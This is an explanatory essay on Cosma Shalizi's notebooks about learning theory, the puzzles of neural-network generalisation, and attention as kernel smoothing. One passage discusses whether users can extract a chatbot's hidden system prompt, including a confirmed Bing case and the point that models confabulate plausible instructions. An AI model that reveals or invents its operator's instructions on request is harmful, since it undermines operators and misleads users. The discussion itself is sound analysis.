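# Cosma Shalizi's notebooks on learning theory, neural networks and transformers

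## What are the notebooks, and what do they take learning from data to be?

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, has kept his working notes, which he calls notebooks, on a public website since 1994. Each notebook is a web page on a single subject, and the index page, *Notebooks*, lists several hundred, from Mesopotamia and Marxism to decision theory and turbulence. A typical page has a few paragraphs of comment, sometimes a short derivation, and then a long reading list with remarks in brackets. One group of pages covers learning from data, including learning theory, neural networks and the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

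According to his university home page, Shalizi trained in the statistical physics of complex systems, which are systems of many variables that depend strongly on one another. His later research is mostly about prediction from dependent data. His main objection to learning theory is that it usually assumes the data are independent.

### How to read a notebook

In *Frequently Asked Questions about the Notebooks*, Shalizi recounts that the notebooks began as a list of keywords he wrote in September 1994 to filter Usenet, a discussion system that came before web forums. He then began elaborating the list, for reasons he no longer remembers, and put the result online on 3 October 1994. It soon became one huge file, and on 13 March 1995, at the urging of its few readers, he split it by subject. The software changed in 2004, but the pages remain simple files that he edits by hand.

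Shalizi keeps the notebooks mainly for his own use, to store references, questions, possible connections and, he says, unavoidable mistakes. Many pages are placeholders with a title and a handful of references, because his interests shift and his time is limited. Some grow into substantial documents years later. A short page is therefore poor evidence that he thinks little of its subject.

In the reading lists, "Recommended" means that Shalizi has read the work, cover to cover if it is a book, apart from a few exceptions that he marks. "To read" means that he has not started or not finished it, so listing a work there is not an endorsement. If a work is in neither list, he has most likely never heard of it. He lists his own papers under "Modesty forbids me to recommend".

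The date at the top of a notebook page is usually that of the last edit, which may have added just one reference to paragraphs twenty years old. Shalizi started adding dates of first writing only in December 2024, and some of those are guesses, since he keeps no archive of old versions. The learning-theory page, for example, has a last-edit date of July 2025 and a first-version date of "before 24 April 2003 (2000?)".

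The page on language models, *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023), drew enough readers that Shalizi added a warning. He writes that the notebooks are always him working out what he thinks, that these notes in particular are likely to contain errors, and that nobody should mistake them for "actual intellectual authority". The page is best known for treating attention, a component of these models, as an old statistical technique. It also has a good example of how a notebook changes under criticism.

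The example concerns the instructions that developers place, out of the user's sight, ahead of a conversation with a chatbot. Users often report that they have got a chatbot to reveal them. Under the heading of a "strong hunch", Shalizi wrote that everyone who thinks so is fooling themselves, and he gave four reasons:

- The underlying model has no means of representing its instructions as distinct from the rest of its input, or of referring from one part of the input to another.
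- Developers could have built something around the model to keep track of the instructions, but they had little reason to.
- It would work better to replace written instructions with numerical vectors fitted to the task, and these need not correspond to any readable text.
- A model asked for its instructions will produce some in any case, out of the statistics of its training text.

He had some evidence of his own for the last point. He got ChatGPT to produce the instructions for a therapy chatbot that did not exist, and they sounded much like the instructions people report.

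After readers objected, he added an update in January 2024. He gave up the third reason, since developers may not know about fitted vectors or may lack the access and computing power to use them, and he now thought that very many applications probably do run on readable instructions. He also conceded that, in his first reason, he may have underestimated what attention can do. He kept the fourth reason. None of his correspondents had shown him a case that the developers confirmed, and he could find no check against the real instructions in a 2023 paper reporting success against more than 200 applications. He asked for pointers to a confirmed case, and the April 2026 version still includes that request, with no answer under it.

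At least one such case predates the notebook. In February 2023 Microsoft confirmed to the technology site The Verge that a list of rules users had obtained from its Bing chatbot was genuine. The word "everyone" is therefore wrong, but the case doesn't affect the fourth reason, the one worth keeping, which is that a plausible set of instructions is not evidence of a real one until somebody compares the two.

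### Data, risk and fitted functions

Shalizi also uses the notes in his teaching. In the syllabus of a 2021 course, *Conceptual Foundations of Statistical Learning*, he describes learning theory as the study of how to fit predictive models to data so that they predict well, on average, on new data. In his *Course Announcement* (2025) for "Statistical Principles of Generative AI", which he taught that autumn, he promises a "stodgy, even resentful, focus on old ideas", and the course treats chatbots and image generators as statistical models fitted by long-established methods. The instructor of *GASPp*, a graduate course on the same subject at the University of North Carolina, draws heavily on Shalizi's materials and thanks him for them.

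The old ideas start from training data, a set of n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). Each x is an input, say the size and age of a house, and each y is the output to predict, say its price. If the output is a number the task is regression, and if it is a category the task is classification. A prediction rule f turns any input into a guess f(x), and a loss function ℓ puts a cost on the error, such as the square of the difference. The risk of the rule is its expected loss on a new pair from the same source:

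R(f) = E[ℓ(Y, f(X))]

Nobody can calculate the risk directly, because it depends on the unknown distribution of the data, but one can calculate the training error, the average loss over the n pairs in hand. *Estimated VC dimension for risk bounds* (McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish, 2011) describes the usual procedure, empirical risk minimisation, which picks the rule with the smallest training error from some class of rules. Least-squares regression and maximum likelihood are both instances. The chosen rule's training error tends to understate its risk, because the search favours rules that fit the accidents of this particular sample. A rule that memorises every pair has a training error of zero, whatever its risk. Learning theory is largely an attempt to work out how big the gap between training error and risk can be.

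A neural network is a prediction rule with a great many adjustable numbers called weights. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The units form layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Training usually starts from random weights and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates how a small change in each weight would change the training error L, then moves all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers L. Each step changes the weights θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the step size.

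A language model, in the narrow sense that Shalizi uses, is a model of the probabilities of sequences of symbols. The symbols here are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model supplies a probability for every token that could come next. The training pairs come from the text itself, with each stretch of text as an input and the token after it as the output. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so the loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.61 for a probability of one in a hundred. To generate text, a program draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats the process. Risk and training error therefore mean the same for a chatbot as for a model of house prices, though the kind of data differs.

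### Probably approximately correct learning

In *Learning Theory (Formal, Computational or Statistical)*, Shalizi sets up the learning problem with inputs, outputs and an unknown relationship between them. He assumes that the correct relationship belongs to a hypothesis class, a limited though perhaps infinite set of candidates. A learning algorithm takes in data and returns a hypothesis. The algorithm is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, with enough data, the error of that hypothesis is as small as we like with a probability as close to one as we like. The error we tolerate is ε, and the chance we accept of exceeding it is δ.

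Shalizi sorts the results in this field into three kinds. Some show that a PAC algorithm exists for a given problem, some establish how much data it needs for a given accuracy or reliability, and some provide new PAC algorithms with additional attractive properties.

His page has no worked example, but the standard one is short and answers the question of how much data. Take a finite class H of yes-or-no rules, one of which is exactly right, and let the algorithm return any rule that makes no mistakes on n independent examples. Consider a bad rule, one that errs on more than a fraction ε of new cases. It gets a single random example right with probability below 1 − ε, and all n of them right with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H|e^(−εn). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving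 for n gives

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With 1,000 hypotheses, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is (6.91 + 4.61)/0.05, about 230.3, so 231 examples are enough. The right-hand side depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, so increasing the number of hypotheses to a million raises the number of examples to 369. Halving ε doubles the right-hand side.

The same formula shows why the class has to be limited. In the broader notebook *Machine Learning, Statistical Inference and Induction* (1999), Shalizi calls it a fairly strong result that blank slates do not work, and that a machine, a baby or a scientist needs some initial restriction on the hypotheses. Suppose each input consists of 20 yes-or-no features, which makes about a million possible inputs, and let H contain every possible rule on them. Then ln|H| is about 0.73 million, and the bound at ε = 0.05 is about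 14.5 million examples. That is far more than the number of distinct inputs, so a learner with no restriction can only look up the answers.

Most useful classes are infinite, which makes ln|H| infinite too. The usual replacement is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of points if its rules can produce every possible yes-or-no labelling of those points. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. Straight lines in the plane can shatter three points that are not in a row but can never shatter four, so their VC dimension is three. If the dimension is a finite number h, the number of distinct labellings that the class can produce on n points grows no faster than (n + 1)ʰ. The chance of a misleading sample shrinks exponentially in n, which eventually outweighs this polynomial growth. So with enough data the training error is close to the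 risk for every rule in the class at once, even if none of the rules is exactly right.

For multi-layer neural networks, though, the VC dimension is very hard to work out. Vapnik and co-workers devised a simulation method for estimating it. The method generates two batches of examples, reverses the labels in one, trains the classifier on both together, and then compares its error on the two batches, measured against the correct labels. A class flexible enough to learn the reversed labels will show a large gap, and the dimension can be estimated from how the gap shrinks as the batches grow. McDonald and colleagues proved that this estimate is close to the true value with high probability, so it can be used in the risk bound with a small margin added. The bound still assumes that the examples are independent.

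### When the examples depend on one another

Shalizi's main complaint about learning theory is that almost all of it assumes the data are independent and identically distributed. He writes in the learning-theory notebook that this frustrates him and is one reason he does not work on the field more. Under that assumption, PAC results more or less follow from extensions of the law of large numbers, the theorem that the average of many independent draws approaches the expected value.

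The worked bound multiplies the n probabilities together, which requires the examples to be independent. Suppose that each example came in ten identical copies, so that 231 examples held only 24 separate draws. A rule with an error rate of five per cent would make no mistakes on 231 independent examples about seven times in a million. On these examples it would make no mistakes with probability 0.29, so with a thousand rules to choose from, the guarantee is worthless.

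Text and time series have the same problem in a less extreme form. Today's share price is close to yesterday's, and the next word of a sentence depends on the words before it. The learner often has only one long history to work with. Shalizi writes that we really need something more like an ergodic theorem, a result showing that averages along a single history of a dependent process converge to the right values.

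He gives the subject its own page, *Statistical Learning Theory with Dependent Data* (2009). Much of the work there relies on mixing, a condition under which the distant future becomes nearly independent of the past. McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2012), in *Nonparametric risk bounds for time-series forecasting*, use a version called β-mixing. The coefficient β_a measures how much the joint distribution of everything up to the present and everything from a steps ahead onwards differs from what it would be if the two were independent. The process is β-mixing if β_a goes to zero as a grows. In that case n dependent observations count as a smaller number μ of independent ones, called the effective sample size, and the usual bounds hold with μ in place of n, with small corrections.

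The resulting guarantees cover standard forecasting models in economics and finance, and they hold even if the model is wrong. But they require a stationary process, one whose probabilities stay the same over time. That assumption is doubtful for web text, because usage and subject matter drift, so this work is only a step towards a theory for language models.

The notebook has changed over the years on how much dependence in the data a theory can allow. In 2008 Shalizi noted that mixing was perhaps necessary only to get an explicit rate of convergence. He later cited a 2010 paper by Terrence Adams and Andrew Nobel, who proved that a finite VC dimension is enough for training error to converge to risk across the whole class under any ergodic process. That convergence may be arbitrarily slow, so the result gives no guarantee to a forecaster with a fixed amount of data. The page still opens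 with his suspicion that strong mixing is often unnecessary, which he calls a pure hunch with no evidence. He has since supplied some evidence in *Rademacher Complexity of Stationary Sequences* (McDonald and Shalizi, 2011), which bounds the error of time-series models without the usual mixing assumptions.

Another remark on the page turned into a paper. While reading work on data that are a random mixture of independent sources, Shalizi observed that a learner sees only one of the sources and should be judged on that one. He thought the idea would carry over to dependent processes and wrote "Perhaps a short paper?" Three years later he added that the paper existed. *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions*, by Shalizi and Kontorovich, proves that a mixture of learnable processes is no harder to learn by this standard than its components.

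The complaint in the learning-theory notebook goes back to about 2000 and is partly out of date. The companion page now lists dozens of papers on dependent data, several of them by Shalizi. But the complaint still seems to me a fair description of the theory that most textbooks teach.

A different question on the same page, which Shalizi credits to a book by Mathukumalli Vidyasagar, remains open. The bound of 231 examples is distribution-free, meaning that it holds however the inputs are distributed, so it has to allow for the worst case. Bounds that use knowledge of the distribution are generally sharper, sometimes much sharper, but they hold only if that knowledge is correct. Shalizi views classical parametric statistics, which assumes for instance that errors follow a bell curve, as learning theory with very strong assumptions about the distribution.

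The learner can, however, estimate the distribution from the sample. Shalizi asks whether one could use half the data to estimate the distribution and then apply the sharper bound to the other half. Splitting the data leaves fewer examples for the bound, and the estimate may be wrong. If these drawbacks always cancelled the gain, knowledge of the distribution would improve a guarantee only when it came from outside the data. Shalizi suspects that such a result would imply something "pretty deep (and depressing)" about observational science as a whole.

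## Why does the success of neural networks puzzle Shalizi, and what is said to have been forgotten?

Learning theory guarantees good prediction for classes of rules that are not too flexible. The neural networks behind today's image classifiers and chatbots are extremely flexible, and they predict well anyway. Shalizi comments on these networks in *Neural Nets, Connectionism, Perceptrons, etc* (2001), a notebook whose dated paragraphs record his opinions over more than twenty years.

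The oldest notes, from about 2000, treat neural networks mainly as a tool for statistical inference. Shalizi was unconvinced by the argument that networks model the mind better than programs that manipulate symbols do. He wrote that calling networks more biologically realistic is like preferring cars to bicycles as models of animal movement because cars touch the ground in four places.

In more personal reflections from 2016, Shalizi says he first met neural networks as an undergraduate in the early 1990s, when the press expected great things of them. They then nearly vanished from the field's main conference. In *Neural Networks* (2022), a lecture for a Carnegie Mellon course, he recalls students telling him that he was wasting their time with an obsolete technique, and he had dropped the topic by 2009. Neural networks revived a few years later under the name "deep learning". He found the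 revival "a bit weird" because the public rhetoric was the same as before and the excitement seemed to go along with forgetting earlier results.

In early 2022, Shalizi listed three phenomena that he thinks researchers ought to understand, and he expanded on his complaint about what has been forgotten. He also admitted that part of his reaction may be sour grapes, because deep learning took over at about the time he got tenure and he felt too inflexible to join in. His complaints are therefore worth checking one by one.

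In a note from May 2023, Shalizi is also puzzled that gradient descent trains networks so well in practice. A network's training error, as a function of its weights, usually has many local minima, and gradient descent could easily end in a poor one. He suspects that the problem has some hidden structure, but says he would "eat some crow" if optimisation is simply much easier than everyone thought.

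### Three phenomena

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that changing the pixels of photographs too slightly for a person to notice could make a leading network label them as ostriches, even though it had classified the originals correctly. They called such inputs adversarial examples. Larger amounts of random noise did not have the same effect, which counts against the obvious explanation that the network has learned what to do only very close to each training image and gives more or less random answers elsewhere. Researchers have since found adversarial examples in networks for text, sound and game-playing. Networks will also classify nonsense images with extremely high confidence. In the 2022 lecture Shalizi writes that no explanation accounts for all the facts and satisfies the experts.

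Networks can also classify new images correctly by using features that mean nothing to people, such as pixels at the edges of the picture. The lecture calls this "alienness and cheating". By the standard of learning theory, it isn't cheating, because a rule that relies on edge pixels has low risk if they predict the label in both training and test images. But the rule can fail when the data come from a different source. The notebook's reading list includes a 2018 study by John Zech and colleagues, who trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from hospitals not used in training.

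Networks also generalise even though they can memorise random labels, which is the hardest of the three phenomena to reconcile with the theory. Shalizi doubts that any of the three is unique to neural networks, and he does not know how they are related.

### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten categories. They trained several networks on the true labels. Then they replaced all the training labels with random ones and trained the same networks again, with the same settings. These are the results without any of the usual devices against overfitting:

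| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.21 million | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

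Guessing would score 10%. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. The networks also fitted images made of pure noise.

So the same network, trained the same way, can have a gap between training and test accuracy of 14 points or 90, depending only on the labels. A bound based only on the class of rules and the number of examples has to allow for the worse case. If a class can produce every labelling of its training points, the counting bound for PAC learning requires more examples than there are, as it did for the class of all rules on 20 features.

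Large networks have this capacity. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any labelling of n points in d dimensions. For the CIFAR-10 images, which they cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, 2n + d is 102,352. Their smallest network had more than ten times that many weights.

They also tested whether techniques for preventing overfitting explain why networks generalise in practice. Random cropping and a penalty on large weights together raised the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, which is useful but too little to explain why it generalises. Random labels took only slightly longer to fit than true ones. Whatever makes training easy is therefore not what makes the trained network generalise, so solving Shalizi's puzzle about gradient descent would not solve this one.

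None of this refutes the theory, because the bounds cover every rule in the class, including those that have memorised noise, and don't predict which rule training will produce.

### What training error hides

In *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024), Shalizi says that he found successful memorisation disturbing, and that in retrospect he shouldn't have. The nearest-neighbour method, which copies the output of the most similar training example, does little except memorise. Yet under some smoothness assumptions, its risk with unlimited data is at most twice that of the best possible rule. He sees no contradiction with anything the field has proved, but he does not "feel altogether easy" about fitting the parts together.

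His attempt to say what bothers him starts from standard regression theory. Suppose that each output is Y = μ(x) + ε, where μ is the true regression function and the noise ε has mean zero and variance σ². We fit an estimate μ̂ to n training pairs. Now keep the same inputs, but draw fresh outputs with fresh noise. The expected squared error at the input xᵢ is

σ² + bias² + variance

The bias is the difference between the average estimate at xᵢ and the truth, and the variance is how much the estimate changes from one training sample to another. On the training outputs themselves, the expected squared error is

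σ² + bias² + variance − 2 Cov(εᵢ, μ̂(xᵢ))

The covariance measures how closely the prediction at xᵢ follows the noise in the training output there. A model that memorises noise has a misleadingly low training error, which is too low by (2/n) Σ Cov(εᵢ, μ̂(xᵢ)) when averaged over all the points.

For a linear smoother this becomes very simple. A linear smoother predicts with a weighted sum of the training outputs, μ̂(xᵢ) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼyⱼ, and its weights depend only on the inputs. Since εᵢ enters only through yᵢ, the covariance is wᵢᵢσ². The sum of the self-weights wᵢᵢ is the model's effective degrees of freedom, which for ordinary linear regression is just the number of coefficients. So

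gap = (2σ²/n) × effective degrees of freedom

The notebook prints σ²/n here, without the 2. This is a slip, because Shalizi's own covariance formula includes the 2. Without it, an interpolating smoother would have an error of σ² on fresh outputs, the same as predicting with the true μ. He correctly gives 2σ² a few lines later.

With σ² = 1 and n = 100, a regression with 10 coefficients has a gap of 0.2. If it is unbiased, its expected error is 0.9 on the training outputs and 1.1 on fresh ones. A smoother that interpolates gives each training point a self-weight of 1, so it has 100 degrees of freedom and a gap of 2. Its training error is zero and its error on fresh outputs is 2.

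But that holds for every interpolator. By definition, each one predicts yᵢ at xᵢ, so they all make the same predictions and errors at the training inputs. The formula is correct, but it doesn't help us choose between them. Shalizi noticed this in 2024 and supposed that some would do decidedly better than others at new inputs. A year later he added that other people had already worked this out, in a paper he calls "great".

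That paper is *A U-turn on Double Descent*, by Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023). Double descent is a pattern in which test error falls and then rises as a model gains parameters, peaks at about the point where the model can just fit all the training data, and then falls again. The second fall appeared to contradict the textbook advice against overly complex models. Curth and colleagues proved that it cannot happen at the training inputs, where all models that fit the training data exactly have the same error. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (Curth, 2024) includes a simulation with 100 training examples. As the regression gains features beyond 100, its error on fresh outputs at the training inputs stays at 2σ², while its error at new inputs falls again. Much of the textbook intuition comes from work on prediction at the training inputs, which may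 be one reason statisticians did not notice double descent earlier.

Decision trees show that two models can both fit the training data perfectly but differ in how noisy their predictions are at new inputs. A tree grown until every training example has its own leaf returns that example's output, noise included. An average of ten such trees returns the same output, so it interpolates too. At a new input, however, the ten trees may return the outputs of ten different training examples. The noise in their average then has a variance of 0.1, compared with 1 for a single tree.

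Curth and colleagues turn this into a measure of complexity at new inputs. For each new input, they sum the squared weights that the model puts on the training outputs. They then average these sums over the new inputs and multiply by n. With n = 100, a model that copies one neighbour has 100 effective parameters, and a model that averages ten neighbours equally has 10.

They then reanalysed the best-known demonstrations of double descent outside neural networks, which used trees, boosting and linear regression. The tree experiment added parameters first by growing larger trees and then, once the trees could grow no further, by adding more trees. Test error began to fall a second time exactly at the switch, and they could move the peak by switching earlier. When they plotted test error against the effective number of parameters, all three double-descent curves became ordinary U shapes. This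 seems to me a convincing explanation for those methods, but the paper doesn't settle the question for deep networks, which started the puzzle.

Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, which Shalizi also recommends, do without probability altogether. They study the interpolator with the smallest norm, a measure of size such as the length of the vector of weights. For norms of this kind, its mean squared error on new data is at most

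D² × (‖f_both‖² − ‖f_old‖²)

where f_old is the smallest rule that fits the old data and f_both the smallest that fits old and new together. D measures how far a rule of norm one can depart from zero on the new inputs while being exactly zero on all the old ones.

Suppose a linear rule has two weights and one training example, with input (1, 0) and output 1. The smallest weights that fit are (1, 0). For a new example with input (0.8, 0.6) and output 1.4, the prediction is 0.8, so the squared error is 0.36. Fitting both examples requires the weights (1, 1), which raises the squared norm from 1 to 2. The rule (0, 1) has norm 1 and equals 0 at the old input and 0.6 at the new one, so D² is 0.36. The bound is D² times the increase in squared norm, 0.36 × 1, which equals the squared error.

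The result doesn't assume that the examples are independent, an assumption Shalizi usually complains about in learning theory. Further assumptions about the data can be added afterwards to show when the two factors will be small. Without them, the bound can't be used as a forecast, because f_both depends on outputs that nobody has seen yet. A small norm isn't enough by itself either. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed images of handwritten digits before fitting them exactly, the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390, but the test error halved, from 1.2% to 0.6%.

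The question is still open for deep networks. *Modern and Emerging Phenomena in Machine Learning* (2026), the Mathematisches Forschungsinstitut Oberwolfach's report on a workshop that March, begins from phenomena that classical theories do not adequately explain. Bartlett likewise writes in a lecture abstract, *Modern machine learning methods*, that the performance of these methods seems to come from mechanisms other than those of classical theory.

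### Do single units mean anything?

Researchers also try to find out how a network generalises by looking inside it. They often pick a hidden unit, one between the input and the output, collect the inputs that activate it most, and conclude that the unit represents whatever those inputs have in common. In *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), Shalizi gives a reason to distrust this method.

His reason is that the weights are not identified, since different weights can give exactly the same predictions. In the simplest case, we swap two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, which only changes the order in which we list them. Shalizi expected continuous symmetries as well. In a purely linear network, the hidden layer is Z = uX and the output is Y = vZ, where u and v are matrices of weights. If we replace u by ru and v by vr⁻¹, where r is any invertible matrix, the output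 is still vr⁻¹ruX = vuX, but the hidden units are now mixtures of the old ones. So if unit 37 responded to one particular grandmother's face in the first network, there is an equivalent network in which no single unit does, and it would be "luck-of-the-draw" that the first network had such a unit.

Shalizi offered this as a place to start and said that nonlinearity would complicate it. Nonlinearity does more than complicate it, because a real network applies a nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately. Suppose the function is tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. If the units now receive z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂, the next layer gets tanh(z₁ + z₂) and tanh(z₁ − z₂), and in general no weighted sum of these equals tanh(z₁).

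In a 1992 paper that Shalizi lists under "To read", Héctor Sussmann proved that for a network with one hidden layer of tanh units, none of them redundant, the predictions determine the weights except for the order and signs of the units. With ten hidden units, that leaves 10! × 2¹⁰ equivalent settings, about 3.7 billion, all containing the same ten units. Rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, also have a continuous symmetry. For example, one can double a unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones without changing the network's predictions. This changes the scale of the unit's response but not what it responds to.

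The rotation argument therefore fails for most ordinary hidden layers, though it applies where a network is linear, as parts of a transformer are. Charles Godfrey and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the symmetries of rectified linear networks may justify looking at single units. Shalizi writes that this sounds "exactly backwards" to him, and that he needs to think again in light of their findings.

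His lecture makes a better, empirical argument. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the images that most strongly activate random combinations of hidden units, and these were just as coherent as the images for single units. If any random combination seems meaningful, the observer may be supplying most of the meaning. But in 2017, David Bau and colleagues checked units against images labelled with known concepts, and found that single units matched concepts more often than random combinations did. So single units can be informative in some networks, but a plausible interpretation of one still needs to be tested.

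The symmetries may be more useful for the puzzle about training. Shalizi cites two papers from the 1990s that point out that a large network has an immense number of copies of its best weights. This could help explain why training from different random starts produces networks that behave almost identically.

### Forgotten results and baselines

Shalizi's main example of forgetting is the history of word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words so that words used in similar ways are close together. In *Neural Nets, Connectionism, Perceptrons, etc* he complains of graduate students, and even young professors, who say that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues invented the idea in 2013. Latent semantic indexing already represented words this way in the 1980s. It takes a table of how often each word occurs in each document and compresses it to a few hundred columns, using the same mathematics as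 principal components analysis, a technique from around 1900. Words that occur in similar documents end up with similar rows. Shalizi also can't see how "self-supervised" learning, in which a model learns to predict one part of its data from another, differs from what statisticians have long done when they fit a time series to its own past.

This is right as history. The best reply, which Shalizi himself makes in the 2022 lecture, is that Mikolov's method "worked really well" and did much better than earlier vectors based on principal components. He cites a 2014 comparison by Marco Baroni and colleagues. Making an old idea work much better is progress, even if people get its origins wrong.

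But Omer Levy, Yoav Goldberg and Ido Dagan found in 2015 that much of the new method's advantage came from design choices and tuning, and that the older counting methods improved by similar amounts when treated the same way. So forgetting the older work hurt the science as well as the history, because a neglected baseline made the new method look more different from the old ones than it was.

The strongest evidence for this part of the charge comes from recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users. In 2019, Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema, Paolo Cremonesi and Dietmar Jannach examined 18 recent neural methods from leading conferences and could reproduce only 7 with reasonable effort. Simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, often beat 6 of those 7 once properly tuned. The seventh clearly beat the simple methods, but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear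 method. Shalizi's lecture cites the study as a case of rediscovering the wheel, but the study found weak baselines, which are a different fault. It did not assess how good the other 11 methods were, and it covers only one field, where simple methods were already strong.

Elsewhere neural methods now work far better than the older ones. Shalizi acknowledged in 2022 that deep networks had produced extremely impressive technology, and that nobody had matched them with shallow ones. Since then, deep networks have been trained to hold conversations and write working software, which nobody has achieved with latent semantic indexing. The older idea is still used, though. Many chatbots look up documents by turning the question and the documents into vectors and picking the closest matches. A neural network now computes the vectors, but the search works as it did in the 1980s.

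## In what sense is attention a form of kernel smoothing?

Shalizi's explanation of attention also starts from a search for the closest stored vectors. Attention is the central step in a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer in the 2017 paper "Attention Is All You Need". In *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, Shalizi argues that attention is a reinvention of kernel smoothing, a method statisticians have had since 1964.

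### From nearest neighbours to attention

Suppose we know the outputs y₁, …, yₙ for inputs x₁, …, xₙ and want to guess the output for a new input x₀. Instead of copying a single nearest neighbour, we could average the outputs of the k nearest inputs, but that gives the closest of them no more weight than the farthest. In 1964, E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson independently proposed weighting every output by similarity. They used a kernel K(u, v), a non-negative function that measures how similar u is to v. By Shalizi's definition, it should be largest when u = v. The prediction is

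Σᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x₀) / Σⱼ K(xⱼ, x₀)

Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to one. This is Nadaraya–Watson smoothing, or kernel smoothing.

For vectors, one possible kernel is exp(u·v), where the dot product u·v multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. We can also multiply the vectors by matrices w₁ and w₂ first. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of coordinates, keeps the exponentials to a manageable size:

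K(u, v) = exp(w₁u · w₂v / √d)

With this kernel, the smoother is the attention formula. The new input is the "query", the known inputs are the "keys" and the known outputs are the "values", although most authors use "query" and "key" for the vectors after multiplication by the matrices. The terms seem to come from programming, where an associative array returns the value stored under a given key.

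In this example, the query is (1, 0), the keys are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the values are 10, 20 and 30. The dot products are 1, 0 and −1, so the kernel exp(u·v) gives 2.72, 1 and 0.37, which add up to 4.09. Dividing each by this total gives the weights in the first row. The second row shows the effect of multiplying the dot products by 5.

| Kernel | Weight on (1, 0) | Weight on (0, 1) | Weight on (−1, 0) | Output |
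|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(u·v) | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 14.2 |
| exp(5u·v) | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 | 10.07 |

In a transformer, each token starts as a vector, and the values are vectors too. In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same tokens, with yᵢ = rxᵢ for another matrix r. A language model smooths the vector at each position using only that position and earlier ones, because the later tokens do not exist yet when it generates text.

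The model also runs several kernel smoothers in parallel, each with different matrices. Each smoother is called a "head". Shalizi first writes the result as an average of the heads, then gives a more general version that stacks their outputs into one long vector and multiplies it by a matrix. He points out that this still allows only linear combinations of kernel smoothers.

Like any kernel smoother, attention has to keep its data. *Queries, Keys, and Values*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, calculates how much data that is for the language model GPT-2 small. For a text of 1,024 tokens, one layer, with its 12 heads, stores about 1.6 million numbers. A recurrent layer of the same width stores 768 numbers, because it compresses everything so far into a running summary.

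### Is "attention" a misnomer?

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott coined the phrase "wishful mnemonics" for the practice of naming parts of a program after abilities it has yet to show. His example was a programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it understands something. Shalizi thinks the name "attention" proves that AI courses should teach this criticism again.

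He gives two reasons. The first is that human attention is selective, whereas this formula gives some weight to every vector. That is true, since an exponential is never zero. But in the second row of the table, one key gets over 99% of the weight, which is selective for most purposes. Selectivity is harder to maintain in a long text. If 999 keys have a dot product of 0 with the query and only one matches it, exp(5u·v) gives the matching key 13% of the weight. Raising that to 99% requires a multiplier of about 11.5 instead of 5.

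Shalizi's second reason is that what people attend to depends on their current state, whereas in a transformer only the similarity between vectors matters. This is fair for the first layer. In later layers, the vector at each position contains information from other tokens, so the same word can produce different queries in different contexts.

A 2022 study by Michael Hassid and colleagues, which Shalizi recommends, gives him better support. They took BERT-type models, which read text rather than generate it, and replaced the attention weights with averages that stayed the same whatever the text. Performance fell by only 8% on average. These models were small by today's standards, but much of what attention did in them did not depend on the text.

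The name also made attention harder for Shalizi to understand. He read the 2017 paper several times and could follow the mathematics, but he couldn't grasp what attention was meant to do. Several tutorials didn't help. He recognized attention as kernel smoothing in March 2023, after reading lecture notes by Percy Liang of Stanford. He concedes that "kernel smoothing" may be clearer than "continuous associative array" only to people with his training.

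### Earlier statements and first experiments

Shalizi assumed that somebody had noticed the connection before him, and he soon found it in *Transformer Dissection* (2019), by Tsai, Bai and colleagues, several of them at his own university. He believes theirs is the first published statement. At least one public statement came earlier, in a conference tutorial that Alex Smola and Aston Zhang gave in June 2019, two months before Tsai and colleagues posted their paper. Smola and Zhang also co-wrote *Dive into Deep Learning*. *Attention Pooling*, from an older edition of that book, starts from a plain average of all the outputs and presents Nadaraya–Watson smoothing as the improvement. The idea has since spread to other fields, including economics, where *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) calls attention a "learnable kernel smoother".

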